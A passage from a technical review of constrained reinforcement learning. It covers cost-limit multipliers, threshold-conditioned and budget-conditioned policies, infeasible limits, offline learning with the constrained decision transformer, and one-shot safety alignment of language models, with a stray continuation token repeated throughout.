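A smaller step size η gives a better guarantee on reward but a slower response. If each episode in the example counts as one step, the constant B in the bound is 24, because C costs 24 more than the budget. At η = 0.1, the bound on lost reward is 28.8, which is useless because the best achievable reward is 20. The actual long-run loss is zero. At η = 0.001, the bound is about 0.3, but λ rises so slowly from zero that the agent uses C for 21 episodes and B for about 500 more before it first tries A. All of these episodes exceed the budget.

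The theorem still holds in that case because a few hundred high-cost episodes make no difference to the average of an endless run, but they matter a great deal to an operator who needs only a hundred episodes. Even after λ has settled, half the episodes exceed the budget, so an agent that must keep a single short episode within its limit needs to condition on something like the remaining budget instead of λ.

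The range of λ used in training also limits which thresholds the policy can meet. If training sampled λ only from 0 to 2, the network would never learn policy A. With a budget of 6, the agent would keep using B as λ rose, and past 2 the network's behaviour would be unpredictable. The tightest limits have the highest optimal multipliers, so the sampled range has to be wide enough to include those values.

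### What the first experiments tested

In their larger experiment, Calvo-Fullana and colleagues required an agent to spend at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of its time in four regions of a square area. They ran the trained policy 100 times for 200,000 steps each, and every run met all four requirements. However, they set the main reward to zero, so the experiment cannot show how much reward the method gives up to meet the requirements.

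Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' experiment also used only one set of requirements. Their algorithm lets an operator enter new requirements at run time, but Sootla and colleagues point out that, unlike Sauté RL, it had not been shown to generalise across budgets. Sootla and colleagues also consider λ a less intuitive indicator of risk than the remaining budget, which is in the same units as the cost.

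### One network and several limits

Two studies from 2026 do test the same trained policies at several limits. *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (Amaya-Corredor, Calvo-Fullana and Jonsson, 2026) simulates buildings that share a power grid. Each building has solar power and a battery, and can postpone some of its demand. The goal is to minimise the buildings' electricity costs while keeping their average combined grid consumption below a percentage of peak demand. A second constraint, with its own multiplier ν, requires each building to meet all its demand eventually.

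Each building has its own copy of λ. After every step, the building updates λ from its own consumption, then moves λ towards the average of its neighbours' copies. Training sampled λ from 0 to 15, took about 27 minutes and produced two networks, one for ordinary buildings and one for those with double the demand. The same two networks handled limits of 27%, 30%, 40% and 50% of peak demand. At 20%, postponed demand kept growing, and Amaya-Corredor and colleagues conclude that no solution exists at that limit.

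Sharing the multipliers was essential. Without it, the buildings stayed within the 27% limit only by postponing demand indefinitely, and the multipliers for the two buildings with the highest demand rose to the cap of 15. With sharing, the method worked for up to 1,000 buildings, and running time grew in proportion to their number. It assumes that one building's actions don't affect another's state, which would not hold for cars in traffic.

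Amaya-Corredor and colleagues also trained 414 policies, each with a different fixed pair of λ and ν. Only seven met the 27% limit without a growing backlog of demand. This test is especially hard for fixed multipliers, because consumption must match demand exactly in the long run and even a small persistent error adds up. Still, the result illustrates how unlikely an operator is to guess a workable pair.

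Another comparison replaced the buildings' separate multipliers with a single central one. The central multiplier settled at 2.11 and the separate ones at an average of 1.49, but grid consumption was the same to within 0.01 kWh. As with policy B, quite different multipliers can lead to the same behaviour.

### Choosing which multipliers to train on

*State-Augmented Learning for Post-Deployment Adaptation of Coexisting O-RAN Applications* (Ko, Jeong and Hong, 2026) applies the idea to a simulated mobile network with seven cells and 100 users. One policy receives λ and switches cells off to save energy. A second policy, which doesn't receive λ, spreads users across the remaining cells. The cost is the share of users who have no coverage or receive less than 80% of the data rate they need. Ko and colleagues tested limits of 3%, 5% and 10% on the average cost. Once per simulated day, λ changes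 by a factor that depends on the percentage difference between the measured cost and the limit.

They found the range of multipliers used in training hard to choose. When they sampled λ from 0.4 to 15, four of the five trained policies could reach the middle of three reference cost levels, but only two could reach the strictest and one the loosest. Widening the range to 0.1–50 improved coverage, but half of the training samples then led to costs above 13%, which no operator wanted. These policies also saved 7 to 9 percentage points less energy than policies trained for a single limit.

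Their solution, called ATTUNE, samples target costs instead of multipliers. A table converts each target into a multiplier, and training corrects the table whenever the measured cost differs from the target. All five policies trained this way covered all three levels, and their average energy savings were within 0.4 percentage points of those of the single-limit policies. So efficient training still requires a rough idea of which thresholds operators will want, even though the best policy at a given λ doesn't depend on the threshold.

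### Comparing the two inputs

Ko and colleagues then compared multiplier and threshold inputs, each with and without correction from measured costs. The uncorrected multiplier came from ATTUNE's table, and the uncorrected threshold was the target itself. The table below shows how many cases had an average cost within half a percentage point of the target.

| Test | Multiplier, uncorrected | Threshold, uncorrected | Multiplier, corrected | Threshold, corrected |
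|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three limits, training conditions | 6 of 15 | 8 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| 50, 75 or 100 users | 3 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 7 of 15 |
| Second policy from another training run | 6 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

Correction made much more difference than the choice of input. Without it, a threshold input did at least as well as a multiplier from the table, which was unreliable even under the training conditions. With correction, the two inputs performed almost equally well, though the multiplier-conditioned policy saved about 0.5 percentage points more energy at equal cost. The threshold-conditioned policy was a simplified version of CCPO without its factorised critic, so the comparison doesn't show how the full method would perform.

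A policy can come close to its cost limit and still exceed it. In the first test, the corrected multiplier kept the cost at or below the limit in 14 of 15 cases, while the corrected threshold did so in only 8. In the second test, all six misses with a corrected multiplier were below the limit. With only 50 users, λ usually reached the bottom of its range before the policy had used its full allowance. In the third test, three of the 20 cases with a corrected multiplier exceeded the 5% limit, by at most 0.07 percentage points. Aiming for 4.8% instead brought all 20 below 5%.

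A threshold-conditioned policy is simpler to operate, because the operator enters a threshold and the policy can respond at its next action. A multiplier-conditioned policy also lets the operator specify a limit, but someone has to measure costs during operation and choose a step size, an epoch length and a starting value. The advantage of the multiplier-conditioned policy is that it can be trained without a constrained algorithm.

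The multiplier also takes time to respond. If the budget in the three-policy example drops from 20 to 6, λ has to rise from around 0.5 to above 2.5, and it rises only when the agent exceeds the new budget. Taking a new starting value for λ from a table shortens the delay if the table is accurate. In Ko and colleagues' simulations, the policy typically took 18 to 19 days to meet the target again after the number of users changed or the limit went from 3% back to 5%, including the ten-day window used to measure the average. Their rule also loosens more slowly than it can tighten, because λ can fall by at most about 39% per update but can rise by much more after a large violation.

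Kinks in the curve of best reward against budget affect threshold-conditioned and multiplier-conditioned policies differently. At the kink at 10, every λ from 0.5 to 2.5 is correct, so an error in λ within that range does no harm, but a threshold-conditioned policy has to start using a different policy at that budget. Between the kinks at 2 and 10, a threshold-conditioned policy can vary its mixture gradually with the budget. The multiplier is 2.5 for every budget in that range, so a multiplier-conditioned policy can distinguish between them only by how often it alternates between policies. Ko and colleagues' proof that λ settles at the right value assumes that cost falls smoothly and strictly as λ rises, which rules out a jump in cost like the one at λ = 2.5.

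### Solving for the multiplier before training a language model

Retraining a language model each time an algorithm adjusts the multiplier λ takes a lot of computation. In *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) therefore calculate λ first and train the model once. They maximize the helpfulness of responses minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a reference model, and require the average safety score to exceed the reference model's by at least b.

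With this penalty, the best model for a given λ has a known formula. For a prompt x and response y,

π_λ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp[ (r(x, y) + λg(x, y)) / β ],

where r is the helpfulness score and g is the safety score. Substituting this into the Lagrangian gives a function of λ alone:

D(λ) = β E_x log E_y exp[ (r(x, y) + λ(g(x, y) − ḡ − b)) / β ].

Here the responses y come from the reference model and ḡ is their average safety score. The λ that minimises D is the optimal multiplier. Anyone with a sample of scored responses from the reference model can estimate D, and its minimum is easy to find because D is convex.

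The penalty also removes the jumps that made the lookup table fail. Suppose the reference policy uses A and B equally often and β is 4. Budgets of 4, 6 and 8 then have different multipliers, about 3.05, 2.5 and 1.95. Huang and colleagues prove that the best policy and multiplier are unique if some policy meets the constraint with some margin and the safety score depends on more than the prompt.

They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a model with 7 billion parameters, and used the same scores to calculate multipliers for eight values of b between −1.4 and 5.4. They then fine-tuned a separate model with each multiplier. The measured safety improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models came close to meeting their constraints. A new safety requirement therefore requires another fine-tuning run but no new responses.

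Other methods shorten such a run or avoid it. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) starts with a model already trained at λ = 2, then adjusts the model and the multiplier together. This second stage took 20 training steps and less than an hour. Looser cost thresholds produced more helpful but less harmless models, as expected.

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) splits training into two stages, first for helpfulness and then for safety. Because exp[(r + λg)/β] is the product of exp(r/β) and exp(λg/β), the resulting model should match one trained for both at once. Changing λ requires repeating only the second stage.

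They also tried a version that needs no training for new trade-offs. It averages the network weights of the helpful model, which corresponds to λ = 0, and a very cautious model trained with a large multiplier λ̄, giving the cautious model a share q. Shares of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 produced models between the two in helpfulness and safety.

In theory, q can reproduce the effect of the multiplier exactly. The formula for π_λ shows that averaging the logarithms of the two models' probabilities for each complete response, then rescaling the result, gives the best model for a multiplier of qλ̄. Averaging network weights is far more practical because only one model has to run, but it isn't guaranteed to produce that model. An operator can therefore choose q without further training but has to test the merged model to find which safety limit it meets.

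## What happens when the budget is too tight to meet?

An operator can enter a cost limit that no policy can meet, and a threshold-conditioned policy will still return an action. Whether a limit is achievable depends only on the costs, so one can work this out separately from the reward.

### The lowest cost any policy can reach

The minimum achievable cost V_C*(s) is the lowest expected future cost that any policy can achieve from state s. A policy can meet a budget δ from that state only if V_C*(s) ≤ δ. Q_C*(s, a) is the lowest expected future cost after taking action a in state s. Finding these values is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which the agent minimises cost and ignores reward, so it needs neither a budget nor a Lagrange multiplier.

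When a policy exceeds its limit, there are three possible explanations:

- No policy can meet the limit. Of the policies A, B and C from earlier, A has the lowest cost, at 2, so a limit of 1 is impossible.
- Some policy can meet the limit, but training hasn't found it.
- The limit was achievable at the start, but a bad action or bad luck has since put it out of reach.

All three look the same in a log of costs. Training an agent on cost alone helps to separate them, but it can't show that a limit is unachievable. If that agent reaches a cost of 2, limits of 2 and above are achievable. A limit of 1 might still be achievable by a policy that this training also missed.

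*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) distinguishes infeasible states, where every policy fails, from infeasible policies, which fail in a state where another policy could succeed. Its example is emergency braking. A controller that checks only whether the next step enters the forbidden region can keep approving actions until the car is too close to stop. Comparing V_C*(s) with the budget at every step gives an earlier warning, because V_C* counts costs that the agent can no longer avoid.

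### What each method does with an impossible limit

In Lagrangian training, the multiplier λ tends to rise while the policy violates its constraint, as *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. With a limit of 1, even policy A exceeds it by 1 in every round, so λ never stops rising. This is harmless in theory, because training selects A, the safest policy available, at any λ above 2.5. In practice, a very large λ can make learning unstable, which is why Bohez and colleagues rescale by λ + 1. If many thresholds share one multiplier, an impossible threshold can also raise the penalty on cost for the others and make the policy too cautious there.

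When the multiplier λ changes at run time, a limit that is impossible to meet pushes λ to the top of its range and keeps it there. An operator can treat a λ that stays at its maximum as a warning that the limit is too tight, although a poorly trained policy could also keep it there.

Sauté RL replaces the reward with a fixed penalty once the budget runs out. The agent then receives the same penalty at every step whether it is 1 unit over the limit or 50, so it has no incentive to prevent further cost. In the ideal version with an infinite penalty, every policy scores minus infinity under an impossible limit, so the method can't rank them. Yu and colleagues use a bounded penalty that keeps growing with the total violation, which gives the agent a reason to keep the violation small.

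In CCPO, the step that computes target behaviour for a threshold has no solution if no policy can meet that threshold, and its λ grows without bound. The same can happen at an achievable threshold if every policy close enough to the current one exceeds it. A trainer could detect either case, but the finished network gives no warning. It outputs an action for a threshold of 1 as it would for any other, with no guarantee that the action is cautious.

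### Why a narrow margin needs more data

The slack ζ is the gap between the limit and the minimum achievable cost, and Slater's condition requires it to be positive. Vaswani and colleagues found that halving the slack can quadruple the data needed for a strict guarantee when learning with a simulator that can start from any state. Liu, Li and Yang (2026) found the same dependence on slack for agents that learn by acting in the environment, in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*.

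A learner with imperfect estimates has to aim for a slightly tighter limit than the real one. Suppose an episode has H steps, each with a reward and a cost between 0 and 1, and the safest policy's expected cost is ζ below the limit. Switching from a policy at the limit to the safest one loses at most H units of reward and reduces cost by ζ, so tightening the limit loses at most about H/ζ units of reward per unit of cost. To lose no more than e units of reward, the learner can tighten the limit by only about eζ/H, and its cost estimates must be at least that accurate. The data required grows with the inverse square of the permitted error, so it grows in proportion to 1/ζ² as ζ shrinks.

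With S states, A actions, H steps per episode and a slack of ζ, Liu and colleagues' method needs about SAH³/e² episodes if small violations are acceptable, and SAH⁵/(e²ζ²) if they are not. The second figure is larger by a factor of H²/ζ². Ignoring constants and logarithms, the strict guarantee with 100 steps takes 100 times as many episodes if the slack is 10, and 400 times as many if it is 5. When small violations are acceptable, the method loosens the limit slightly during planning, which creates some slack and removes ζ from the formula.

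The lowest limit therefore determines how much data an adjustable policy needs for a strict guarantee. If the minimum achievable cost is 2 and operators can choose limits from 3 to 30, the slack ranges from 1 to 28, so in the worst case the guarantee at 3 needs 28² = 784 times as much data as the one at 30. Vaswani and colleagues can estimate the slack to within a factor of two, but the number of samples this takes again grows as 1/ζ², so it is hard to tell a barely achievable limit from an impossible one.

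These counts assume a manageable number of states. *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in q_π-realizable Constrained MDPs* (Tian, Yang and Szepesvári, 2024) gives an algorithm whose data requirement depends on the number of features describing the states rather than the number of states. The algorithm can also satisfy its constraint strictly. However, every policy's value must be close to a weighted sum of those features, and the simulator must be able to restart from any state already visited.

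### The budget that every episode needs

The minimum achievable cost is an average, so it is the wrong test if every episode has to stay within the limit. Suppose an action with zero cost leads with equal probability to a state with a minimum future cost of 0 or to one with a minimum of 10, and those future costs are certain. The minimum average cost is 5, so the agent can meet a limit of 6 on the average. If no episode may cost more than 6, the agent can't take this action.

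Castellano and colleagues define a minimum safety budget k*(s, a) for such limits. In their setting, each step does either no damage or one unit, and the minimum budget satisfies

k*(s, a) = max over possible s′ of [ d(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k*(s′, a′) ],

where d is 1 if the transition can cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent chooses its best next action, but the formula assumes the worst possible next state. An algorithm can set every k* to zero and apply the formula repeatedly until the values settle. The agent then subtracts damage from its budget as it occurs, and takes only actions whose minimum budget is no larger than what remains. Castellano and colleagues prove that this rule allows exactly the policies that stay within the limit with probability one. The learner can also ignore any state where every action needs more than the full budget, which shrinks the search for a high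 reward.

Learning k* takes relatively little data because the agent only has to discover which transitions are possible, without estimating how likely they are. If every possible transition has a probability of at least μ, the number of samples needed for each state and action is about

(1/μ) log(2S²A/p),

where p is the accepted chance of missing a transition. With 100 states, 4 actions, μ = 0.01 and p = 0.05, this comes to about 1,430 samples. The slack does not appear in the formula. The drawback is that a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one, so in many real environments the minimum budget may be too large to be useful.

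### Safe states and safe actions

Brahmanage and Kumar use the minimum achievable cost to decide which actions a policy may take under a limit on average cost. Their method, budget-conditioned reachability (BCRL), adapts reachability analysis from control theory, which usually finds the states from which a system can avoid forbidden states indefinitely. BCRL instead finds the states from which an agent can keep its total cost within a budget.

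For a budget δ, a state s is safe if V_C*(s) ≤ δ, and an action a in a safe state is safe if Q_C*(s, a) ≤ δ. Every safe state has at least one safe action, because the lowest Q_C* among its actions equals V_C*(s). The policy receives both s and δ, and may choose only safe actions. The sets of safe states and actions depend only on cost, so they stay the same while the agent learns to maximise reward. The agent therefore needs no multiplier, and it doesn't have to keep adjusting its cost estimates as the policy changes.

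The budget also has to change as the agent moves. In a deterministic environment, subtracting each cost from the budget as it occurs works perfectly. If an action has a cost of 2 and the minimum future cost from the next state is 3, then Q_C* is 5. An agent that starts with a budget of 6 has 4 left in the next state, which is enough. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that, for deterministic policies, taking only safe actions under this rule is equivalent to meeting the constraint.

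### Why exact tracking fails under chance

With a discount factor γ of 1 and a budget of 6, the zero-cost action from the previous example counts as safe because its Q_C* is 5, the average of 0 and 10. Since the action incurs no cost, exact tracking leaves a budget of 6 in either next state. In the state with a minimum cost of 10, the agent then has no safe action. It can fall back on the lowest-cost policy, but the average cost may still exceed the budget. If the agent incurs a cost of 6 after the good outcome and 10 after the bad one, the average is 8.

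BCRL therefore uses a soft budget update:

δ′ = V_C*(s′) + (δ − Q_C*(s, a))/γ.

The agent receives the minimum cost of the state it reaches plus any surplus the action left, which here is 6 − 5 = 1.

| Outcome | Minimum future cost | Budget with exact tracking | Budget with soft update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Bad | 10 | 6 | 11 |
| Average | 5 | 6 | 6 |

The surplus shrinks only when the agent chooses an action with a higher minimum cost than the safest one, not when it has bad luck. An unlucky starting state doesn't reduce the surplus either, because each episode's starting budget is the minimum cost from that state plus the surplus. If half of episodes start in a state with a minimum cost of 2 and half in one with a minimum of 8, the average minimum is 5. A limit of 6 then leaves a surplus of 1, and the starting budgets are 3 and 9.

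The soft budget therefore differs from an ordinary remaining budget. It can rise from 6 to 11 even though no past costs are cancelled, and an episode that reaches the bad state may incur a cost of 11 under a limit of 6.

### What BCRL guarantees

The main theorem assumes that the limit is at least the average minimum cost over all starting states. Any policy that takes only safe actions under the soft update then has three properties:

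- It always stays in states where its current budget is achievable.
- Its expected future cost from any such state is at most its current budget.
- Its expected total cost is at most the original limit.

The surplus after a safe action is never negative, so the new budget is always at least V_C*(s′). This proves the first property. For the second, Brahmanage and Kumar add the action's cost to the discounted average of the next budgets:

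c + γE[δ′] = c + γE[V_C*(s′)] + δ − Q_C*(s, a) = δ.

The last step holds because Q_C*(s, a) is defined as c + γE[V_C*(s′)]. Therefore, if future costs stay within the next budgets, the total cost stays within the current budget, and the proof extends this to any number of steps. Averaging over starting states gives the third property.

The guarantee lowers the reward somewhat, because the soft update gives every next state the same surplus. Boutilier and Lu's method can instead move surplus to the states where it would earn the most reward.

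BCRL also checks each action separately, so it can't offset a high-cost action with a low-cost one. If A and B were single actions with costs of 2 and 10, a budget of 6 would rule out B. The agent would always choose A and earn 10, although choosing each action half the time would meet the budget on average and earn 20. Brahmanage and Kumar acknowledge that their condition can be stricter than the original constraint in stochastic environments.

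### Learning the safe set from records

The theory uses exact values of V_C* and Q_C*. In practice, BCRL estimates them from recorded transitions in three stages:

1. It learns the minimum future cost with implicit Q-learning, a method that evaluates only actions present in the data. An asymmetric loss pulls the estimate towards the cheapest recorded actions.
2. It attaches a random budget to each recorded transition, drawn uniformly between the action's estimated Q_C* and the largest possible budget, and computes the next budget with the update rule.
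3. It learns a high-reward policy from these extended transitions, again with implicit Q-learning. The policy imitates recorded actions and gives more weight to those with better-than-expected reward.

Every transition is useful for training, because even a very costly action is safe under a large enough budget. Training never pairs a risky action with a budget below the action's estimated minimum cost, and Brahmanage and Kumar found no need for an extra penalty. But the lack of such examples only discourages unsafe actions, whereas the theorem requires that the policy never take them.

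The theorem for the soft update also doesn't cover their tests on recorded data, which use a form of exact tracking at run time. The evaluation procedure subtracts the actual costs so far from the limit, spreads the remainder evenly over the remaining steps, and converts it to a discounted budget. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 20 over 300 steps becomes a starting budget of about 6.3.

### A noisy grid and a crowded strait

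Brahmanage and Kumar first tested BCRL on a small grid where they could compute the optimal policy with a linear program. The agent loses one unit of reward per step until it reaches its goal. It moves in the chosen direction with probability p, and otherwise slips in one of the other three directions. Lowering p makes costs harder to avoid, and below some value the linear program has no solution because no policy can meet the budget.

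At both budgets tested, BCRL met the cost limit wherever the linear program found a solution. It earned slightly less reward than the optimum, and the gap closed as the movements became more reliable. This experiment used known transition probabilities, so it supports the theory but doesn't test how well BCRL learns the minimum cost from data.

The maritime experiment uses about two years of ship records from the Singapore Strait, covering about 125,000 voyages by tankers and cargo ships. The policy controls one ship while the others replay their recorded routes. It receives a reward of 100 for reaching its goal and a cost of 1 for each ten-second step spent within 555 metres of another ship. The tests covered the most congested 20% of scenarios. Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with three other adjustable offline methods: CAPS, which switches between several policies, and LSPC and CCAC,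 which use generative models of the recorded behaviour.

| Controller | Time close to another ship | Goal reached | Average distance from recorded route (m) | Average speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human captains | 30% | 100% | 0 | 4.44 |
| BCRL | 26% | 88% | 52 | 3.65 |
| CAPS | 23% | 73% | 87 | 5.67 |
| LSPC | 17% | 23% | 252 | 8.47 |
| CCAC | 11% | 0% | 371 | 21.41 |

BCRL reached its goal most often and sailed most like the captains, but it spent more time close to other ships than any other learned policy. LSPC and CCAC spent little time close to other ships, but that doesn't show that they sailed well. CCAC never reached its goal and averaged about 42 knots, faster than any loaded tanker can sail. CAPS is a more serious rival to BCRL. It spent less time near other ships but completed fewer voyages.

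BCRL improves on the captains by only four percentage points, with a standard deviation of three across training runs. The replayed ships can't react to the policy's ship as real crews would. Brahmanage and Kumar report no cost threshold for this task, so the results show that BCRL can produce plausible navigation, but not whether it obeys a budget in the strait.

### When the estimated minimum is wrong

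BCRL rules out safe actions or treats an achievable budget as impossible if its estimate of V_C* is too high, and the agent accepts budgets it can't meet if the estimate is too low. In the example with a budget of 6, suppose the estimate for the bad state is 6 instead of 10. The free action then appears to have a minimum cost of 3 and a surplus of 3, so the soft update gives the agent budgets of 3 and 9. If the agent spends the apparent surplus in both states, the real costs are 3 and 13, which average 8.

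The soft update can't correct this error because it uses only estimated costs. Exact tracking accounts for unexpected costs, so it may be more robust when V_C* is uncertain, even though it has no guarantee when outcomes are random.

Brahmanage and Kumar tested the effect of poor cost estimates by stopping the cost estimator's training early. The effect varied widely between tasks, although they describe it as minor. In CarCircle1, a simulated driving task, the policy's cost was 0.50 times its limit with full training and 2.79 times its limit when training stopped at 20%. In the HalfCheetahVelocity running task, the cost barely changed, from 0.63 to 0.70 times the limit.

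The cost estimate also depends on the expectile, a setting in the loss function that determines how strongly the estimate leans towards the recorded actions with the lowest costs. A low expectile should bring the estimate closer to the true minimum, but it also favours actions whose costs the network has underestimated. Brahmanage and Kumar say that a lower expectile makes the estimate more conservative, but lowering it from 0.4 to 0.2 increased the policy's cost in seven of eight tasks. In HopperVelocity, the normalised cost rose from 0.21 to 1.19. The exception was BallRun, where the cost fell from 3.79 to 0.07. In DroneRun, however, the higher setting made the policy so cautious that it earned almost no reward.

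Brahmanage and Kumar also counted how many recorded actions the estimator classified as safe. With a remaining budget of 15 or more, it classified almost all of them as safe in most tasks. They take this as a sign that the safe set isn't too restrictive, but an overly optimistic estimator would produce the same result.

### Refusing, minimising or relaxing

A system that has an estimate of the minimum achievable cost can reject an impossible limit before the episode starts and report the lowest limit it can meet. Because the estimate may be wrong, the system should add a safety margin, although this will also rule out some achievable limits. Refusal is of little use once the episode is under way, because the system still has to act.

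The obvious fallback is the policy with the lowest expected cost. In Brahmanage and Kumar's grid experiment, the agent switches to the action with the lowest Q_C* whenever it leaves the safe set, mainly to handle rounding errors in the budget. This limits the harm but ignores the reward. In many tasks, the lowest-cost policy is to stay still. If staying still has no cost, every budget can be met, but the operator will complain that the system does nothing.

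A different approach is to relax the limit at a price. Ding, Huan and Ribeiro (2023), in *Resilient Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, search for the policy and the limit together. If u is the amount by which the limit rises and h(u) is a price chosen by the user, the problem becomes

maximise R*(ε + u) − h(u).

The solution, called a resilient equilibrium, is the point where relaxing the limit slightly further would add as much penalty as reward. In the three-policy example, suppose the limit is 1 and the penalty for raising it by u is u²/4. Between budgets of 2 and 10, each extra unit adds 2.5 to the reward. The marginal penalty, u/2, reaches 2.5 at u = 5, so the limit rises to 6 and the agent mixes A and B equally. With a steeper penalty of 2u², the limit rises only to 2, the lowest achievable limit.

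Ding and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists under mild conditions, and give two algorithms that converge to a solution. Slater's condition has to hold only for the relaxed problem, so the method still applies when the original limit is impossible to meet. Relaxation is especially useful when several limits can be met separately but not together, because the penalties for relaxing each limit determine which of them is loosened. BCRL's extension to several costs keeps only the actions that are safe for every cost, so it doesn't resolve such conflicts. There may be no such action if braking avoids one hazard and accelerating avoids another.

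Penalizing relaxation this way can also loosen a limit that the agent could have met. With a limit of 6 and the same penalty of u²/4, the best solution raises the limit to 10, because the first units of relaxation add very little penalty. A constant penalty of 3 per unit, which works like SCARED's exact penalty, avoids this. A limit of 6 then stays at 6, and an impossible limit of 1 rises only to 2.

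Ding and colleagues choose the relaxed limit during training. A system with a threshold-conditioned policy could instead choose it at run time and pass it to the network, if it had a good estimate of the best reward at each budget. The system would also have to show the operator the new limit, because otherwise someone who entered 1 would not know that the policy was using a limit of 6.

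## Can a policy for every cost limit be learned from recorded data?

BCRL learned to steer ships from recorded voyages that covered a wide range of costs. Such records are attractive for training policies with adjustable limits. CCPO's agents had to collect experience at each chosen threshold, whereas a single log can already hold cautious, ordinary and reckless journeys, each with a known cost and reward. A trainer can use every journey as an example of the reward achievable at its cost, even if the driver had no limit in mind.

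A learner that has only recorded data can't check its estimates by acting. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) points out that this matters more for cost than for reward. If every reward estimate is 5 too high, the ranking of policies stays the same. If every cost estimate is 3 too low, a policy with a cost of 12 appears to meet a limit of 10. An online learner would run that policy, measure a cost of 12 and raise its Lagrange multiplier. An offline learner gets no new episodes, so its multiplier stays too low. If the cost estimates are too high, the policy becomes too cautious, and the offline learner can't correct that either.

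### What a log can teach at each limit

Suppose a log holds four trips by delivery robots in the same area:

| Trip | Cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 40 |
| 2 | 8 | 60 |
| 3 | 10 | 50 |
| 4 | 25 | 90 |

With a limit of 10, the best permitted trip earns a reward of 60, while the best trip with a cost of 10 or more earns 90. Liu and colleagues use the difference, here 60 − 90 = −30, as a rough measure of how hard a dataset is at a given limit. If the difference is negative, a learner that maximises only reward will tend to break the limit, but if it is positive, the most rewarding behaviour is already safe and ordinary offline reinforcement learning may be enough. When Liu and colleagues deleted the high-reward trajectories that exceeded the limit, standard algorithms with no cost signal became much safer.

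The measure depends on both the limit and the data. In the example, the difference at a limit of 5 is 40 − 90 = −50. An adjustable policy is therefore harder to learn from the same log at tight limits than at loose ones, and the log also contains fewer trips that a tight limit permits.

The test data in this field are designed to cover many costs, unlike a shipping company's records. Liu and colleagues ran an online safe-learning algorithm while gradually raising its cost threshold, and kept the trajectories from throughout training. Where many trajectories had similar costs and rewards, they removed some so that no combination of cost and reward dominated.

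### Asking for a reward and a cost

Liu and colleagues' constrained decision transformer (CDT) avoids estimating the cost of a new policy. It extends the decision transformer, a 2021 method that treats control as a prediction problem. A transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, takes as input the recent states and actions of a recorded trajectory and the total reward still to come in it. It learns to predict the recorded action from these inputs. CDT adds another input, the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from the present step to the end of the trajectory. Halfway through trip 2, for example, the inputs might include a remaining reward of 35 and a cost-to-go of 5, and the network would learn to predict what the robot did next.

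These totals are unknown at run time, so the operator supplies targets for them. After each step, the system subtracts the reward earned and the cost incurred from their respective targets. If the targets start at 60 and 8 and the first step earns 2 at a cost of 1, they become 58 and 7. The cost target is therefore the exact, undiscounted budget remaining. If the total cost exceeds the initial target, the cost target becomes negative, which never occurs in the training data because recorded costs are never negative.

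Unlike the original decision transformer, which outputs a single action, CDT outputs a probability distribution over actions and is trained with a bonus for randomness. On five simulated robot tasks with a cost limit of 10, a deterministic version of CDT exceeded the limit on four, reaching 17.5 times the limit on one. Liu and colleagues suggest that a deterministic policy is more prone to systematic errors, which take the agent into situations missing from the data, where further errors build up.

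### A target is not a ceiling

An operator who enters 10 means "at most 10", but the network has learned what trips with a cost of about 10 looked like. In the example, trip 3 is such a trip, and it earned 50. Trip 2 earned more at a cost of 8, so it is the better choice under a limit of 10, but the network learned to associate it with an input of 8.

The operator also has to choose a reward target, and may ask for a combination of reward and cost that never occurred in the data, such as a reward of 80 at a cost of 10. The policy could then exceed the cost limit to earn 80, or stay within the limit and earn less. The training objective doesn't prioritize either target, because it uses both only as inputs for predicting an action.

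CDT's data augmentation gives the cost priority by adding examples of impossible requests. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. It draws a cost between the lowest and highest in the data.
2. It draws a reward above the best one recorded at that cost.
3. It finds the highest-reward trajectory whose cost is no more than the drawn cost.
4. It adds a copy of that trajectory, with the targets shifted to start at the drawn reward and cost.

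For a requested reward of 80 and cost of 10, step 3 selects trip 2. The copy of trip 2 keeps the same states and actions but adds 20 to every reward-to-go and 2 to every cost-to-go. A network trained on such copies should respond to an impossible request with the best permitted behaviour in the log. This also helps with the ceiling problem, but only if the operator asks for more reward than trip 3 earned.

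A single lucky trip can distort the method's results. If one robot earned a reward of 90 at a cost of 2 because the streets happened to be empty, its trip would become the example for almost every impossible request. Liu and colleagues therefore remove isolated outliers and draw from several trajectories near the best one.

The augmentation greatly reduced the cost. With a limit of 10, CDT's normalised cost on the five tasks ranged from 0.45 to 0.88. Without augmentation it was above 1 on every task, ranging from 1.35 to 1.89. A standard decision transformer with the cost target as an extra input ranged from 1.32 to 11.83. In another experiment, Liu and colleagues kept the cost target fixed and raised the reward target. The policy trained without augmentation eventually exceeded the limit, while CDT's reward levelled off and its cost stayed within the limit.

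They then kept the reward target fixed and changed the cost target after training. CDT's actual cost rose with the target but stayed below it, and levelled off when the target was higher than any cost in the data. A simpler network that imitated actions given the state and the trajectory's total cost partly adapted to targets within the recorded range. Above that range, its cost rose sharply in one task and its reward fell in the others.

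Levelling off above the recorded range is good behaviour, but looser limits are easier to handle than tighter ones, as they were for CCPO. If the limit is below the lowest recorded cost, the augmentation has no trajectory within the limit to copy.

### How much of the data matches the request?

*Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* works out what a network like CDT would learn from unlimited data with perfect training. Let F be the requested pair of reward and cost. The policy is

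π(a|s, F) = π_data(a|s) · P(F|s, a) / P(F|s),

where π_data is the mixture of behaviours in the records, and P(F|s, a) is the probability that a recorded trajectory ends up with exactly F after action a. In other words, the policy starts from what people usually did and favours actions that often led to the requested result.

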